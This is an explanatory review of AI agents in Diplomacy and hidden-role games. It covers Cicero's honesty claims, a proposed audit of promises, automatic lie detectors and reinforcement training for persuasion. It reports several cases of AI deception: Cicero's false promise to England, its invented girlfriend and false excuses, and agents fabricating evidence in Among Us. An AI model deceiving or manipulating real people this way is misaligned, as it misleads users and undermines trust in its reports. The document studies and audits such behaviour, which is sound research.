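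The harness can also track promises, with GPT-4o as the judge. In eight games per model, the average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Promises of support had the highest rate, with each of the four models breaking between 66% and 76% of them. Some of these may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because models often wrote invalid support orders and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The rates are not comparable with Cicero's, which are a share of all messages rather than of promises.

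The media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a more public version of the same idea, in June 2025. Seven of its 18 models play at a time, and each can send up to five private or public messages per negotiation phase. Every reported that the most successful models lied and betrayed others, while Claude often chose peace over winning. None of the models trained on the games, so these results describe how existing models played.

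### Do models negotiate like people?

To compare how models and people negotiate, Li and colleagues first labelled uses of their eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 human games. Eventual winners used the tactics more often than losers, even when both held the same number of centres, so the difference was not just because winners had more pieces to discuss.

The researchers then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three models answer the last message in each. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Llama that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters. Magistral came closest to the human players' mix of tactics, and the reasoning version of Llama was furthest from it. That version differed from the humans most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered personal thoughts and reassurance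 less often than the humans did.

Part of the gap may come from message length. The method records whether each tactic appears in a negotiation and divides by the number of sentences. A person who apologises in a one-sentence message gets a rate of 1, while a model that apologises once in four sentences gets 0.25. A wordy model can therefore look less human even if it uses the same tactics.

Li and colleagues also trained the models on 18,420 human messages from periods when the sender was gaining centres. This brought the models' tactics closer to people's, but usually not by much. One measure of similarity improved by 2.2% for the reasoning version of Llama and by 0.7% for Magistral. The models never played a game, so it is unclear whether sounding more like successful players would help them win.

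### A tournament of secret teams

More recent evidence comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game similar to Werewolf. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one AI model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The games cost about $20,000 to run.

The evil players know who their teammates are, but the good players don't know whom to trust. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the evil team's leader, the Demon, secretly kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

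OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest rating. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. If the difference is *d*, the stronger player's expected win rate is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

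Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a 430-point lead gives odds of 10^(430/400), or about 11.9 to 1. This is equivalent to winning 11.9 of every 12.9 games, or 92%.

This calculation assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength, although playing good and playing evil require different skills. Blanco's (2026) Spanish summary of the tournament, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equally good at lying, and that OpenAI's advantage came from the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. If so, Astra's lead may come more from detecting lies than from telling them.

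One of Patel's examples shows how isolated evidence can mislead a team. Astra was playing evil against Claude Opus 5.5, and its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate who could still be useful when dead volunteered to be accused by the Demon. The good players executed this teammate, and one of them then used a special power to confirm that the accusation was true. They wrongly assumed that someone who exposes an evil player must be good, so the Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and evil won.

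Patel is impressed by such schemes but also reports that the games expose limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning. The design is also a limited test of negotiation. Each team consists of copies of the same model, so the results don't show whether a model would work well with strangers, as DORA failed to do. The teams are also fixed from the start, whereas alliances in Diplomacy can change.

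### What a sound test would need

No published test appears to have matched a current general-purpose model against Cicero or strong human players in full-press Diplomacy. The games in *Democratizing Diplomacy* and Every's project were between models, and *DipLLM* used Cicero as a baseline only for play without messages. Nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra would beat Cicero, and the 2025 results are a poor guide because models have improved so much since. According to Blanco, Astra is rated 580 Elo points above OpenAI's March 2026 model, enough to win 97% of games between them.

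A sound test would put a single copy of the agent among varied partners, including people and several unrelated programs. This would show whether the agent does well only among its own copies. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) is a step toward such a test. In its game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion, models compete against other models that adapt. The benchmark has no maximum score that would end its usefulness, because a new model can always beat the current leader. But its rankings are relative to the other models in the game, so a top rank is weak evidence of how well a model plays with people.

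The agent should also play the same people repeatedly, under a name they can recognise. If its score falls over ten games, those people have probably found a weakness or stopped trusting it. An agent that betrays an ally in the last turn of a single anonymous game faces no consequences, but in repeated games it would have to play that person again.

Testing each agent with turns of five minutes, fifteen minutes and a full day would show how much it depends on its opponents being in a hurry. The players should know that they may face a machine, and the organisers should include some games without one. Otherwise players can score well at spotting machines by calling everyone a machine, as they could have done in the games with several copies of Cicero. Comparing these games with ones where the players know which opponent is the machine would show how much distrust hurts the agent's results.

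To measure what talking contributes, the organisers would need to enter a silent version of the agent, with the same planner, in games where everyone else can negotiate. Adding a version that discusses only moves would show whether friendly conversation helps beyond coordination. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games against people, which is too few to detect any but a very large effect. If scores have a standard deviation of 28 points per game, each version would need about 250 games for a true difference of 5 points to equal two standard errors. With six people playing for two hours per game, comparing two versions would take about 6,000 hours of human play.

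## Checking whether the agent is honest

In discussing their results, Bakhtin and colleagues write that although lying is common in Diplomacy, they reached human-level play by controlling Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta AI's announcement describes Cicero as "informing other players of its plans", and Meta's project page lists "its use of honesty" among Cicero's strengths.

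Members of the team made stronger claims elsewhere. Mike Lewis, one of the paper's authors, tweeted that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". In the Reddit session of December 2022, MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero might change its mind about moves it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, added that Cicero only "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

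"Largely honest" is a claim about how often Cicero misleads people, so counting its misleading messages could test it. Testing "never intentionally" also requires a record of what Cicero was planning when it wrote those messages.

### What the design secures

To keep Cicero's words consistent with its actions, Bakhtin and colleagues based each message on the single move Cicero was planning for that turn, so the dialogue model never received a fake plan.

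However, players talk about much more than their own next move, and the planner controls only some of it.

| Subject of the statement | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Cicero's move this turn | The planner's current choice |
| The listener's move this turn | A plausible move that suits Cicero |
| Either player's moves on later turns | A model that imitates people |
| A third player's moves | The dialogue model |
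| Reasons, past events and private life | The dialogue model |

The filter that compares draft messages with the intent covers only Cicero's own move for the current turn, so a false promise about next year can pass. Because Cicero keeps replanning, even a promise about the current turn may be out of date a minute later.

### The evidence of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues made the best-known case against Meta's claims in *AI Deception* (2023). They examined transcripts of Cicero's games and report finding many examples of deception that the original paper left out.

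Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some goal other than telling the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text. A program meets this definition if its behaviour follows a pattern that people would call deceptive in a human, whether or not the program has beliefs or desires. They also divide an honest commitment into two parts: the speaker has to mean it at the time, and then has to keep it.

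Their main example comes from Game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both would keep their units out of, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

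In another game, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, but attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria.

In the last example, which doesn't involve moves, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, another player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues took the exchange from a post by Emily Dinan, a lead author on the Cicero paper.

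The journal *Patterns* published the survey in 2024. When the news agency AFP asked Meta for a response, Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions, according to AFP's report in Inquirer, *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*. Meta said that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy. In that reply, Meta gave no other explanation of the messages to England, but not contesting the claim doesn't mean Meta conceded it.

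Park and colleagues write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies". Their examples show that it could mislead people badly, but they don't count how many promises it made or kept, so we can't tell how often it did this. In the later games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, Cicero broke fewer detectable commitments than people did. That fits the description "largely honest", though a single well-timed lie can decide a game.

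### How the design could produce these examples

Cicero's invented girlfriend is the easiest falsehood to explain. The dialogue model tended to make up details about a personal life, and the team's list of blocked phrases evidently missed this one. The planner had no part in the story, so it probably wasn't a tactic, although Park and colleagues suggest it may have helped by making Cicero seem human.

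The researchers themselves let players believe that Cicero was human, because they wanted to know whether it could pass as a person and expected players to treat a known program differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. After the study, the team asked players for permission before publishing their conversations.

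The attack on Russia also fits the design. A non-aggression agreement covers future turns, but Cicero had only a forecast of those turns from a model that imitates people. The planner chose again each turn, and earlier promises carried so little weight that a modest expected gain could outweigh them. Cicero could therefore easily break such an agreement, though this doesn't establish what the planner calculated in that particular game.

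Cicero's explanation to Russia may have been true. The planner predicts other players' moves, so its records could show whether it had predicted an attack. But the dialogue model had no reliable access to the planner's reasons, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. The reply could just be what a human player would typically write after attacking an ally.

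The North Sea example is harder to judge. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it offered England protection. The order of the messages supports them, but the messages alone don't establish which move the planner had chosen when Cicero wrote to England, since its messages to Germany may also have described moves the planner hadn't yet chosen.

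If the invasion was meant for a later turn, neither the plot with Germany nor the promise to England was based on a move that the planner had chosen. The dialogue model reads all of Cicero's conversations, so Cicero could have been imitating people, who often reassure a neighbour while plotting against them.

If Cicero was already planning to attack that turn, the promise was false when Cicero made it, and the safeguards failed. The training data could also have caused the false promise, because the dialogue model learned from the full collection of messages, including the lies. Park and colleagues list training on a "truthful" subset of the data among Meta's precautions, but Meta used that subset to train the model that labelled old messages.

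The labels may not have removed the problem. When a human player had told Germany the truth and England a lie, the labelling model read both conversations to predict that player's moves, so it could have labelled the reassuring message to England with the player's real, hostile move. From enough such examples, the dialogue model could have learned to write reassuring messages when Cicero planned to attack. The filter that discards drafts likely to hurt Cicero's score could then have favoured those messages over more revealing ones.

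Both explanations are inferences from the design. Either way, a player that was arranging an attack promised to protect England, which is deceptive by Park and colleagues' standard. They also call the deception "premeditated", but whether it was depends on what Cicero was planning when it made the promise. Cicero's planner did not model how a conversation would affect a relationship over later turns, so it probably did not plan to win England's trust first and exploit it later.

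### Silence and excuses

Cicero also misled people by going silent, according to Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on it. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, published in August 2026, Zijlstra says that Cicero generally didn't lie about what it was doing. But when it was about to attack a player, or do something else the player would resent, it often stopped writing to them, because its drafts were honest about the plan and a filter rejected all of them on the grounds that sending them would hurt Cicero. It sometimes also went silent when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

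On the next turn, if its plan still involved working with the player, Cicero quite often apologised for not having seen their message in time and said that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who often say such things after failing to reply. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. Players often forgave the move as an honest mistake and stayed allied with Cicero, which also kept what it had gained.

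The excuse was usually false, because Cicero had normally taken the message into account before choosing its orders. The silence probably arose because the filter removed honest drafts that would have hurt Cicero's position, and the excuse because the dialogue model imitated a common apology. Together they could have the same effect as a planned deception, even if no part of the program planned to deceive.

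Zijlstra's explanation of the silence doesn't quite match the published design. The filter that estimates a message's effect on Cicero's score discards at most three of the eight drafts, so it can't reject them all by itself. Zijlstra may be describing an earlier version, or several filters working together. Hostile plans were unlike most of the dialogue model's training examples, so drafts based on them may have failed the other filters more often. If each draft had a 90% chance of rejection, all eight would fail 43% of the time.

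The rules for starting conversations may also have contributed, because after the first two years they favoured players Cicero planned to cooperate with. The model that determined when to send messages didn't receive Cicero's plans as input, but it did receive the conversation, so it could imitate people who go quiet when a conversation turns hostile.

Goff gives a more favourable account in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. According to Goff, Cicero didn't volunteer information without a reason, but it usually answered specific questions honestly. More truthful versions were more likely to tell players about attacks on them, yet they performed better because those players would later believe a promise of peace. Goff concludes that Cicero, like the best human players, learned that lying is a poor strategy.

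Cicero can't have learned this as a person would, because its dialogue model received no reward for winning. It seems more likely that the team compared versions and kept the more truthful ones. Goff's and Zijlstra's accounts, neither of which gives a count, are otherwise compatible, since an agent can answer most questions honestly and still go silent when the answer would put it at a disadvantage.

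### An audit of promises

Many of these disagreements come down to what Cicero was planning when it sent a message. An audit could settle them as follows:

1. Whenever the agent sends a message, save the text, its planned move, its forecasts for later turns and any drafts that the filters rejected. Save the same information when it leaves a message unanswered.
2. Have two people who can't see the plans mark every promise and factual statement.
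3. Compare each one with the plan at that moment, with later plans and with the final orders.
4. Sort the failures into four groups.

A promise is *false when made* if it contradicts the agent's plan when the agent sends it. It is *later abandoned* if it matched the plan at first but the plan changed. The agent is *misleading by omission* if it knows its plan contradicts what the listener has good reason to believe and doesn't correct that belief when it has the chance. A statement is *ungrounded* if the agent had no plan or fact to base it on.

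Here is an invented log from one five-minute turn, in which the agent plays Germany with a fleet in Denmark and an army in Munich.

| Time left | Message | Plan at that moment | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:30 | Tells England that the fleet will stay in Denmark | Fleet stays in Denmark | Fleet entered the North Sea | Later abandoned |
| 3:45 | Tells France that the army won't enter Burgundy | Army enters Burgundy | Army entered Burgundy | False when made |
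| 3:20 | Tells Italy that the army won't enter Tyrolia | Army enters Burgundy | Army stayed out of Tyrolia | Kept |
| 2:30 | Doesn't answer when England asks if the fleet is still staying | Fleet enters the North Sea | Fleet entered the North Sea | Misleading by omission |
| 1:50 | Promises Russia that it can have Sweden next year | No planned move for next year | Germany took Sweden next year | Ungrounded |
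| 0:40 | Tells Austria that it was putting its son to bed | None | It has no son | Ungrounded |

Germany broke three of its four promises, but the log shows that only the promise to France was false when Germany made it. Germany at first intended to keep its promise to England, and its promise to Russia was never based on a plan. Somebody who saw only the messages and orders might call all three lies.

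Germany still didn't correct its promise to England after the plan changed, although it had two and a half minutes to do so and England had asked directly. The rejected drafts would help an auditor judge why Germany stayed silent. If a filter discarded an honest answer because the answer would have helped England defend itself, the silence served the attack. If the agent was still generating a reply when time ran out, the silence was a technical failure, though England was equally misled.

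A conditional promise, such as Cicero's offer to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, can look unbroken as long as nobody invades. The auditor should therefore check whether the agent's own plan would cause the invasion.

The auditor can also run the program again with a different plan. If Germany sends France the same reassurance when the plan changes from entering Burgundy to holding in Munich, the planned attack didn't cause the reassurance, and the model was probably imitating what people usually say to France. But if the reassurance appears much more often when the plan is to attack, the model has learned to hide attacks. Meta released Cicero's code, so researchers could try this on positions like the one in Game 438141.

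An audit like this is practical, since Wongkamjan and colleagues already recorded Cicero's intents in their games with people. But it would need a large sample to show that false promises are rare. If an auditor checked 300 promises and found none that were false when made, the actual rate of false promises could still be as high as about 1%.

### Detecting lies automatically

An auditor can't look up a human player's plan, and many programs don't keep one in a readable form. Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies from the messages and the board. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) provides data for this from 12 games between people. The players marked whether each message they sent was a lie, and 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) were marked as lies.

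Wongkamjan and colleagues later sorted these lies by type in *Should I Trust You?* (2025). Of these, 286 concerned moves, 28 feigned trust or loyalty, 27 were false excuses and 24 withheld information. Most of the rest went under "other". So people also use false excuses and omissions, though the players may not have thought of withholding information as lying.

The same paper introduces a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true. It uses a parser to work out what the sender is proposing, then uses Cicero's value function to compare what would happen if each player kept to the proposal or didn't. Let *i* be the player who receives the proposal and *j* the player who makes it. The proposed moves are *â*ᵢ and *â*ⱼ, while *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the moves they might make instead, and *u* is a player's expected score. The detector calculates three quantities:

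- Bait = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ), which is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest.
- Switch = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), which is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the deal.
- Edge = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), which is what a dishonest sender gains if the recipient accepts.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises help in return. In this invented example, Italy expects a score of 20% if it accepts and Austria keeps its promise, 15% if it ignores the offer and Austria still keeps its promise, and 9% if it accepts and Austria attacks. Austria expects 22% from attacking if Italy has accepted, and 14% if it hasn't. The Bait is the 5 points Italy gains by accepting an honest offer, the Switch is the 11 points it loses if the offer it accepted is false, and the Edge is the 8 points Austria's attack gains from Italy's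 acceptance.

A small neural network combines these three numbers with a numerical representation of the message's wording. The researchers trained it on 1,844 messages from the 12 games and tested it on another 1,000, of which 80 were lies. They compared it with an earlier network from Peskov and colleagues and with Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose language model. In one version of the Llama test, they asked the model directly whether a message was deceptive, and in another they had it compare the proposal with the orders Cicero predicted.

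| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual detector | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Same detector, with proposals corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Earlier network | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama, asked directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparing orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |

The counterfactual detector flagged 20 messages and was right about 19 of them, but it missed the other 61 lies. When Llama judged messages directly, it flagged almost half of them. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, hardly better than the 8% expected from flagging at random. A current model might do much better, so this is weak evidence about language models in general.

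The researchers wanted to catch as many suspicious messages as possible, but their detector misses most lies, although it is usually right when it flags a message. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could extract. The detector's main signals don't apply to a feigned friendship, an invented girlfriend or a false claim not to have seen a message, and it can't flag silence.

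The 95% figure is uncertain as well. It is based on only 20 flagged messages, and the training and test messages came from the same set of games, so the network may have learned particular players' habits. In a much larger collection that Meta provided, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of those they checked to be deceptive. The reviewers compared proposals with the final orders, so they may have counted some changes of mind as lies.

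The detector's alarms would be less reliable if lies were rarer. It wrongly flagged one of the 920 honest messages in the 1,000-message test set. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1% of messages were lies, about 69% of its alarms would be correct. For an agent like Cicero, the detector would be most useful for choosing which messages an auditor should examine first.

### Breaking the rules and breaking a promise about the system

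Even a complete audit wouldn't settle whether Cicero did anything wrong. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and every player knows this. If England's player lost the North Sea to a broken promise, they could have lost it the same way to a person. In that respect, the deception resembles a bluff in poker, which few people would call immoral.

This defence covers only what the players had agreed to. They had accepted that others might lie about alliances and attacks. It's less clear that they had accepted a program posing as a person with a girlfriend, since they didn't know a program was playing.

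Whether Meta described Cicero accurately is a separate question that doesn't depend on the rules of the game. A poker program may bluff, but its developers would still be wrong to advertise it as one that never bluffs. Meta told AFP that Cicero was a research project trained only for Diplomacy, which is relevant to how much harm the deception could do, but not to whether the claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" was true.

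The critical essay *We need to talk about Cicero* goes a little too far in complaining that the original paper mentioned no misbehaviour at all. Bakhtin and colleagues did report that Cicero occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans", and their supplement discusses the invented personal details. But they presented these as errors that made Cicero play worse or seem less human. They didn't tell readers that it could promise a player protection while arranging an attack on them, or profit from a false excuse.

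The evidence is compatible with "largely honest" if that means most of Cicero's statements about its current move matched its plan when it sent them. It doesn't support the broader impression that players could rely on Cicero's word. The only direct evidence for "never intentionally" is the testimony of team members who watched its plans change, and they have not published the logs for Game 438141.

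## Training social reasoning through games against other agents

Cicero learned to talk by imitation, so its language training didn't reward messages for helping it win. Some researchers expect that an agent trained by playing would develop much better social skills. A program stops learning from a fixed set of exercises once it has mastered them. An opponent that is also learning keeps getting harder to beat, because it learns to exploit the program's weaknesses and block its easy wins. In a game of alliances or hidden roles, a player who keeps winning must also be good at predicting what the others know, what they want and how they will react to a message. If this is right, researchers don't have to define social intelligence or label examples of it, because they can train the agent on the score set by the game's rules.

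The argument can fail in two ways. A program might win with methods that work only with particular partners or against particular opponents, as DORA did among its own copies. Or it might learn real social skills that are no use outside the games it trained on.

### Early evidence from Avalon

Self-play had produced a strong backgammon program by 1995. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach from there through AlphaGo to OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. Programs trained this way found their own strategies. Dota players know from the start who is on their team, but Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wanted a program that could work out whom to trust (*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, 2019).

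They chose the five-player version of Avalon, in which three good players face two spies who know each other. Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. The players on the mission then secretly choose whether it succeeds, and a single spy can make it fail. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the good side wins unless a spy called the Assassin correctly guesses which player is Merlin, a good player who knows who the spies are. Merlin therefore has to help the good side without making this knowledge too obvious.

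Their program, DeepRole, keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles. After each public event, it raises the probability of assignments that make the players' actions likely and removes those that are now impossible. For example, if two players go on a mission and it fails, they can't both be good. Its networks learned through self-play to estimate each side's chance of winning given these beliefs. On a popular Avalon website, DeepRole outperformed people as a teammate and as an opponent, although it had practised only with copies of itself.

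DeepRole thus learned through self-play to play well with people, which DORA had failed to do. The difference may be that Avalon offers few moves and so leaves less room for private conventions. But researchers wrote DeepRole's rule for updating beliefs, and self-play only taught it to judge how favourable a position was given those beliefs. DeepRole also ignored conversation, which takes up much of a human game. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) later reported exact solutions to several versions of Avalon with up to six players.

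An agent can also handle the conversation in Avalon without learning through play. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads and writes the messages while a separate probabilistic model, trained on records of more than 100,000 games, estimates who is evil. Playing only on the good side, the agent won 67% of its games against novice human players.

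Cicero is also weak evidence for the hypothesis. Only its planner went through self-play, so its results can't show that games teach an agent to talk or to understand what others say. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Cicero's design keeps reinforcement learning from directly controlling its messages, which may limit how much the messages can improve.

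### The recipe for language models

More recent projects train the language model itself, usually in three steps:

1. Choose games in which the rules decide the winner. Otherwise another language model has to judge the conversations, which is expensive and unreliable, and the learner may find ways to please the judge without getting better.
2. Have the model imitate winning players, so that it can write valid moves and sensible messages.
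3. Let the model play, and reinforce what it did in the games it won.

Many of these projects use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has a model play several times from the same starting point and compares the results. Each game's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model wins two games out of eight, each win gets about +1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training then makes what the model wrote in the better games more likely and what it wrote in the worse ones less likely. There is usually also a penalty, similar to the anchor in piKL, for moving away from the starting model.

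With GRPO, a model learns nothing about winning from a group of games that all end the same way. In a group of eight games, a model that wins 5% of the time has about a 66% chance of losing them all, while one that wins half the time has less than a 1% chance of eight identical results. This is a practical reason to train against opponents of about the same strength, which copies of the learner always are.

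### What carries over from two-player games

Liu and colleagues trained small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game, mainly to see whether this would improve their reasoning on other tasks. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%.

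The gains were much smaller for models with more prior training. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved from 60.4% to 61.8%. Ordinary training may therefore also provide much of what Qwen3-4B-Base learned from the games.

The results in games support the same conclusion. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of its games on average and the trained model 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model with no training on these games won 57.6%. In the negotiation game, the instruction-tuned model won 46.2%, compared with 33.2% for the model that had practised that game. This is the paper's most relevant comparison for negotiation, and the result is unfavourable to self-play.

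Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game in *MARSHAL*. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, the same small poker game and a reduced version of Hanabi, in which players cooperate without seeing their own cards. They then tested it on a harder game related to each. The model improved by 28.7% in a larger poker game and 22.9% in a harder Hanabi. However, they scored Hanabi with copies of the model playing together, so some of that gain could come from conventions that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't share.

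Yuan and colleagues also put the trained models into systems in which several copies debate or work together on exam questions. Scores rose by 3.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 10 points, or three more correct answers, on a mathematics competition with only 30 questions.

These experiments support the claim that games can teach habits of reasoning, such as working through cases one at a time. They provide less evidence about social reasoning, because the training games have at most two players and no hidden teams.

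### Rewarding wins alone

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested whether rewarding only wins is enough in larger games. They used six hidden-role games. In each, the model being trained took one seat, in a role that changed from game to game, and models that weren't learning filled the others. The reward was 1 if the model's side achieved its objective and 0 if it didn't, so the average reward is in effect a win rate.

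| Game | Average during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 61% | 63% |
| One Night Werewolf | 52% | Close to where it started |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 48% | 50%, after a peak of 75% |
| Spyfall | 40% | 50% |
| Avalon | 25% | 39%, up from 23% |
| Werewolf | Not given | 38%, after a peak of 88% |

Secret Hitler gave the clearest positive result, probably because its elections and policies leave a public record of who did what. In Werewolf, the model learned a strategy that worked very well for a while, but later lost it.

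The result of a game is weak evidence of which messages helped. A player can identify every werewolf and still lose because the others vote badly. Someone else's good play can also win the game for a player who talked nonsense. Basic GRPO gives every message in a game the same credit, so it can distinguish useful messages from useless ones only by averaging over many games.

One result fits this explanation particularly well. When the model always played the Assassin in Avalon, it improved steadily with wins as the only reward. The Assassin's result depends largely on a single guess about who Merlin is, so the reward is closely tied to one skill. The model also learned to say very little before guessing.

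### Rewarding particular skills

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded two skills separately. The first, social reading, means inferring what others know, want or will do. They showed the model part of a game and scored its guesses about who belonged to which team. In Avalon, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, rose from about 55% to 78%. Three other models improved by 6 to 11 percentage points.

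These figures come from a prediction task rather than full games, and the starting accuracy was low, given that calling everyone good in a five-player game is right 60% of the time. The pattern of improvement is more persuasive. Accuracy rose from about 0.58 to 0.71 at the first mission, and from 0.48 to 0.85 at the second, when the model had more evidence. A model that had only learned to call more people good, or to format its answers correctly, would probably have improved by similar amounts at both.

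Social influence means changing what others believe or do through talk. To measure it, the researchers had the model write one message about a proposed Avalon team. The other players voted once without the message and again after reading it. The reward depended on whether the final vote matched the model's goal and on how much the message shifted the other players' votes. The success rate rose by 11 to 21 points across five models. In One Night Werewolf, where the model tried to get others to vote for an innocent player, the gains ranged from 2 to 29 points.

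Trying to influence other players can backfire if an agent suspects the wrong person, because it can persuade them to vote out a teammate. In a test with no training, researchers told Qwen3-4B to plan how it would influence the other players in Werewolf, and its win rate on the good side fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, its win rate rose to 34%.

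Finally, they combined the two rewards and trained the model to play a whole side. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained model played the villagers against nine models playing the werewolves, and won 72–96% of games depending on the opponent.

Zhang and colleagues treat the win rate as an independent check because the reward did not include winning. The check is not fully independent, however, because the reward did include events such as voting out an opponent, which is how villagers win at Werewolf. Blinded ratings of complete games also favoured the trained model, by 2.5 to 1.4 on a five-point scale. The researchers describe the raters as invited people but also mention an "evaluator model family", so a program may have supplied some of the ratings.

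### Rewarding a message for what it does to beliefs

Sarkar and colleagues had already used rewards of this kind in a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When somebody reports a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject a suspect. The program polls every living crewmate on whom they would vote to eject, both before the discussion and after each message.

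These answers provide two training signals. For listening, the model learns to give a higher probability to the real imposter. For speaking, a crewmate's reward is

*r* = *B*(after the message) − *B*(before the message),

where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the real imposter. Suppose three crewmates are left and give the imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, for a total of 0.9. If a message raises these to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 1.6 and the speaker earns 0.7.

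A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with both the listening and speaking signals won about twice as often as one that learned only from the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from the listening signal. The crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games after the imposters had trained against them for several rounds.

The agents also made up evidence. The reward depends on whether listeners end up suspecting the right player, so an invented sighting of the imposter earns the same reward as a real one if the others believe it. Sarkar and colleagues think this could be dangerous outside the game.

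### Playing games the model has never seen

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (November 2026) got much better results from training on wins. They trained models on three hidden-role games (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider) and tested them on three others (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon).

The models first learned to imitate GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B (Google's open 27-billion-parameter model) from 292 games that one of the three had won against another model. In the reinforcement stage, the model being trained played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation model played its teammates, and Gemma played the other team. For each update, the researchers dealt 36 starting positions and had the model play each one eight times. The main run of 180 updates took nearly 52,000 games.

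In the tests, the trained model played every seat on its team against Gemma. The table shows its win rate before training, after imitation and after reinforcement.

| Model | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% → 49% → 81% | 20% → 33% → 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% → 57% → 81% | 39% → 40% → 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% → 61% → 82% | 46% → 48% → 56% |

All three model sizes reached about the same level on the games they had practised, well ahead of GPT-5-mini's 64%. None of them beat GPT-5-mini on the held-out games, where it won 56%. Training mainly improved their play in the practised games, with some benefit in related ones.

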